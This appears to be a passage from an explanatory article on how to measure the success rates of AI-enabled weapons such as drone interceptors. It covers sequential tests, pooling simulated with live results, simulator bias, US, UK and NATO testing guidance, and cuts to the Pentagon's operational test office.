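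The order of the launches matters more than in a test with a fixed number of launches. An interceptor that always hits against sky and always misses in front of trees would pass after nine launches if the crew flew the launches against sky first. Drawing the conditions at random for each launch prevents this, but the crew spends more time moving targets. Scoring rulings also matter more. After one miss, the weapon needs 14 hits to pass, but if a scoring conference rules that miss a "no test", it needs only nine. The conference would have to rule on each launch before the next one, preferably without knowing how close the test is to ending.

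### Combining simulated and live results

Testers with 200 simulated runs and ten live launches can pool the results, but if each simulated run counted as much as a live launch, the simulated runs would determine the outcome. One Bayesian method counts each simulated run as a fraction of a live launch. Bayesian statistics, which the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends, starts from a prior, a statement of what the testers believed before the results came in. A flat prior, which like Benedict's calculation favors no success rate over another, has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the results.

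Suppose the interceptor succeeds in 170 of 200 simulated runs and 8 of 10 live launches (these figures are invented). At a weight of one tenth, the simulated runs count as 17 successes and 3 failures. The estimate is

(1 + 17 + 8) / (2 + 20 + 10) = 26 / 32 = 81%.

The same calculation gives a 90% interval of 69% to 91%, so the true rate has a 90% probability of lying in that range if the prior and the weight are right. Live launches alone give 53% to 92%. The pooled estimate of 81% is just above an 80% threshold, but the probability that the true rate is above 80% is only about 61%. Reporting the 81% without the interval would mislead an official deciding whether to buy the weapon.

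| Weight of a simulated run | Estimate with 8 of 10 live hits | 90% interval | Estimate with 6 of 10 live hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 53% to 92% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 69% to 91% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 78% to 89% | 82% |
| 1 | 84% | 80% to 88% | 83% |

At full weight, two more misses in the live launches change the estimate by only one point, so a program learns little by flying them.

No formula gives the right weight for simulated runs. At a weight of one tenth, 200 simulated runs count as 20 live launches, twice as many as the crew flew, which is already generous for a simulator that nobody has checked thoroughly. Testers should choose the weight before they see the live results and show the results for other weights, as the table does. The simulated runs must also differ in their seeds and conditions to count as 200 runs.

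### What a biased simulator does to the estimate

Suppose the simulator draws trees as smooth green shapes, and the classifier easily finds drones in front of them. The simulated success rate is 85%, but the real one is 60%. If the crew gets the expected 6 hits in 10, pooling the simulated runs at one-tenth weight gives 75%, which is 15 points too high.

Adding simulation runs makes the error worse. With 1,700 successes in 2,000 runs at the same weight, the estimate rises to 83%, and the interval narrows to about 79% to 88%, well above the true rate.

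Ten live launches may be too few to expose the bias. If the simulator's 85% were correct, six or fewer hits in ten would happen only 5% of the time, so testers could treat such a score as a warning. A weapon with a true rate of 60% would score that low 62% of the time, but one with a true rate of 75% would do so only 22% of the time. Testers would therefore usually miss a bias of ten points and have no reason to lower the weight.

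The Department of Defense guidebook on artificial intelligence gives several reasons to expect such errors. A simulator may omit a real-world feature that people consider irrelevant but the model responds to. It may get the timing of sensor messages slightly wrong, or leave out some of the randomness in the sensors and software. Live flights cover only a small part of the simulated conditions, and the guidebook notes that validation methods cannot reach regions with no live data where behavior may be highly nonlinear. The 200 runs therefore should not all get the same weight. If the crew has flown against sky but never in front of trees, the simulated tree flights should get almost no weight, however good the sky results look.

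The guidebook cites a proposal for checking fast, simple simulations against slow, detailed ones, with live tests as the highest level. Comparing simulators catches errors that a simplification introduces, but not errors that all the simulators share, such as the smooth trees.

### What programs have published

The best-known flights of learned controllers took place on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a flying testbed. In 2020, DARPA, the defense department's research agency, held a simulated dogfight in which a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. Five wins in five trials give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 55%, and these trials involved only one pilot in one contest.

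DARPA then moved such programs to the real aircraft. It reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including the first dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take control. It did not publish who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so a success rate pooled across all 21 would not describe any single version of the weapon. The flights showed that a team could change flight software quickly and keep flying safely, which was a large part of their purpose.

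The Air Force has announced first flights of two designs for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October 2025. The Air Force has not published how many missions it has scored or a success rate for the software that directs the aircraft.

Programs with cheap drones can more easily afford to measure a success rate. The defense department's Drone Dominance program, which buys small attack drones in bulk, announced a first-phase price of about $5,000 each and invited 25 vendors to a fly-off at Fort Benning in February 2026. At that price, the 25 launches of the fixed test above would use $125,000 worth of drones. The program's announcements list vendors, prices and orders but not hits per launch. Accounts of the Bumblebee's assessment at the same base in July describe hits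 and near misses without giving totals. At Falcon Peak, the 15 to 30 intercept opportunities cited by the Yuma official would have been enough for a sequential test if each of the 20 or more systems had that many. If the vendors shared them, each got about one.

Programs that change their software between events can at least publish a trend. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes growth curves, which plot major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over time. Engineers use these curves, a method borrowed from hardware reliability, to predict when a system will be good enough. The guidebook acknowledges that most such models ignore changes in the environment. If the failure rate falls because the crew moved from a wooded range to a desert, the curve will look as if the software improved.

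### What official guidance asks

A US Department of Defense manual issued in December 2024 sets the rules for operational testing of systems that use machine learning. It requires "robust statistical analysis" and testing with "scientific rigor". Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, including kinds of examples missing from the training data. Simulation may complement live results once the department has validated it for that purpose. The manual sets no confidence level, minimum number of runs or rule for weighting simulated results.

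The manual covers less than its title suggests. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would apply to a drone's image classifier, but not to the controllers that flew the X-62A in dogfight tests or to a language model that plans missions.

Two nonbinding guidebooks on developmental testing, both from 2025, fill part of the gap. The February guidebook on artificial intelligence discusses reinforcement learning briefly and leaves generative AI to later editions. The September guidebook on autonomous systems covers weapons that act physically, whatever kind of AI they use, but not decision aids for people. The three documents therefore contain no detailed US guidance for testing a language model that drafts a plan for an officer to approve, even though its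 output varies more from run to run than a classifier's.

The September guidebook gives the clearest procedural advice. It warns that repeating a test under identical conditions shows some of a system's variability, but not how the system behaves across the conditions it will meet, which the guidebook estimates could number in the billions or trillions. It also notes that department regulations already require scientific test design, so a program that ignores the guidebook's statistical advice may still be breaking a rule.

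Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It requires project teams to manage and assure AI throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk, but lets them set success rates and sample sizes. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, commit members to test AI within well-defined uses over its whole life cycle. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 added a plan for shared testing arrangements. These commitments cover who should test and when, but not how to judge a result such as one miss in six.

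The US rules changed in 2026, though apparently not on this point. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that JCIDS, the process by which the services set requirements, was replaced in January and that the main acquisition instruction changed in April. The February guidebook's advice on requirements relies on JCIDS, so that advice is already out of date. The log lists no revision of the testing manual up to April, but this is weak evidence that the manual is unchanged, because the log doesn't list its first edition either.

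### The test office after the cuts

DOT&E, the Defense Department's operational test office, wrote the manual and is best placed to demand a success rate when a program offers a demonstration instead. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. Former officials agreed that the cuts might speed up fielding but feared losing an independent check.

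*Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 126 to 30 and that 90 programs left its oversight. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the remaining staff had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know. The reorganization streamlined some processes, but staff told the auditors that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their account, but it is consistent with the size of the cuts.

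Pooling depends on test data, and the cuts also interrupted the office's access to that data for about two months by stopping a support contract. GAO asked whether the department should build its own repository instead of relying on one run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Nobody can combine ten launches from one event with ten from the next without a lasting record of each trial's build, condition and result.

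Outsiders can now check less of the Pentagon's weapons testing. DOT&E issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but on July 30 its director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military access card. The department says adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into a profile of American weaknesses. The concern is real for a learned weapon, since an enemy could use a table of success rates by background to choose where to fly, such as in front of trees. Two members of Congress objected in August, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports online. A public summary could give the overall rate, its interval and the number of trials while keeping the conditions secret.

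### Arguments over the remedy

The binomial formula applies to learned systems as it does to other weapons, because it does not depend on how a weapon works internally. Testers who interpolate between test points need performance to vary smoothly, but testers who randomly sample the conditions soldiers will face will find hidden pockets of failure about as often as the soldiers do. Such sampling is difficult because no list of field conditions exists, and an enemy will choose the conditions that suit the weapon least. Testers can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often a build succeeds on a given mix of conditions, and they can make that mix wider and more random than they usually do, but they cannot calculate how well it represents a future war.

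Other critics think an average is the wrong thing to measure. The Department of Defense guidebook on artificial intelligence says that extreme errors are not unusual in learned models, and that developers can often improve worst-case performance only by giving up some average performance. A requirement that mentions only the average therefore rewards developers for accepting worse extreme errors. In a hypothetical case, one interceptor hits 92% of the time but turns toward friendly troops on one flight in 500, while another hits 85% of the time and never turns toward them. A test of 25 launches would miss the first interceptor's fault 95% of the time and rate that interceptor higher.

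Showing that such a fault occurs on fewer than one flight in 1,000 takes 2,995 flights without the fault, which is impractical. Searching deliberately for the fault is far more efficient, but it shows only that a failure exists, not how often soldiers would encounter it. A determined search will also find some failure in almost any learned model, so rejecting learned weapons on that basis would rule out nearly all of them. It is better to use success rates for what the weapon should usually do and have a monitor enforce limits on what it must never do. The autonomous-systems guidebook accepts less evidence about the learned part when a validated monitor is on board. That seems reasonable for keeping the weapon inside a range boundary, but not for telling friend from enemy.

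Program managers' objection that cost and schedule rule out repetition is largely right for long-range missile defense, where testers have to rely on simulation. Testers can repeat launches more often with small drones, where the main limits are range time and crews. A sequential test cuts the number of launches by roughly a third, and flying several vendors' drones on the same days spreads the cost of setting up each condition. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems predicts that its staged procedure will more than pay for itself by avoiding later repairs, but it gives no figures. The companion guidebook warns that building and validating a simulator could itself be long, complex and expensive. A program with a $5,000 drone may find it cheaper to skip the elaborate simulator and launch 50 drones.

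The strongest argument for moving fast is that war is the only fully realistic test. An enemy changes its drones every few months, so a success rate measured in spring may be out of date by autumn, and troops who use an early version will meet conditions that planners did not anticipate. Fielding early and monitoring closely would give better evidence than another month on the range. Official guidance partly supports this approach. The Department of Defense manual instructs program managers to set criteria for retesting after fielding, and testers to support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version. The autonomous-systems guidebook describes certifying a system task by task, so soldiers could use an interceptor against drones seen against the sky while testers are still evaluating it against drones seen against trees.

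The argument depends on someone monitoring the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten military AI projects, chosen from more than 300. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample, but a program that relies on monitoring in place of testing ought to know whether anyone will do it. Oversight is also limited on the middle tier, a faster pathway that skips many of the usual acquisition steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of the pathway's roughly 110 programs in February 2026. Some DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could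 use the pathway to avoid certain operational tests.

Monitoring also overstates the success rate, because crews cannot report drones that neither they nor their interceptors noticed, and so some failures go unrecorded. More staff would not fix this. To correct the rate, someone has to fly known targets past fielded units from time to time and count how many the interceptors find. This is another test event, but it has the advantage of using the real weapon, crew and surroundings.
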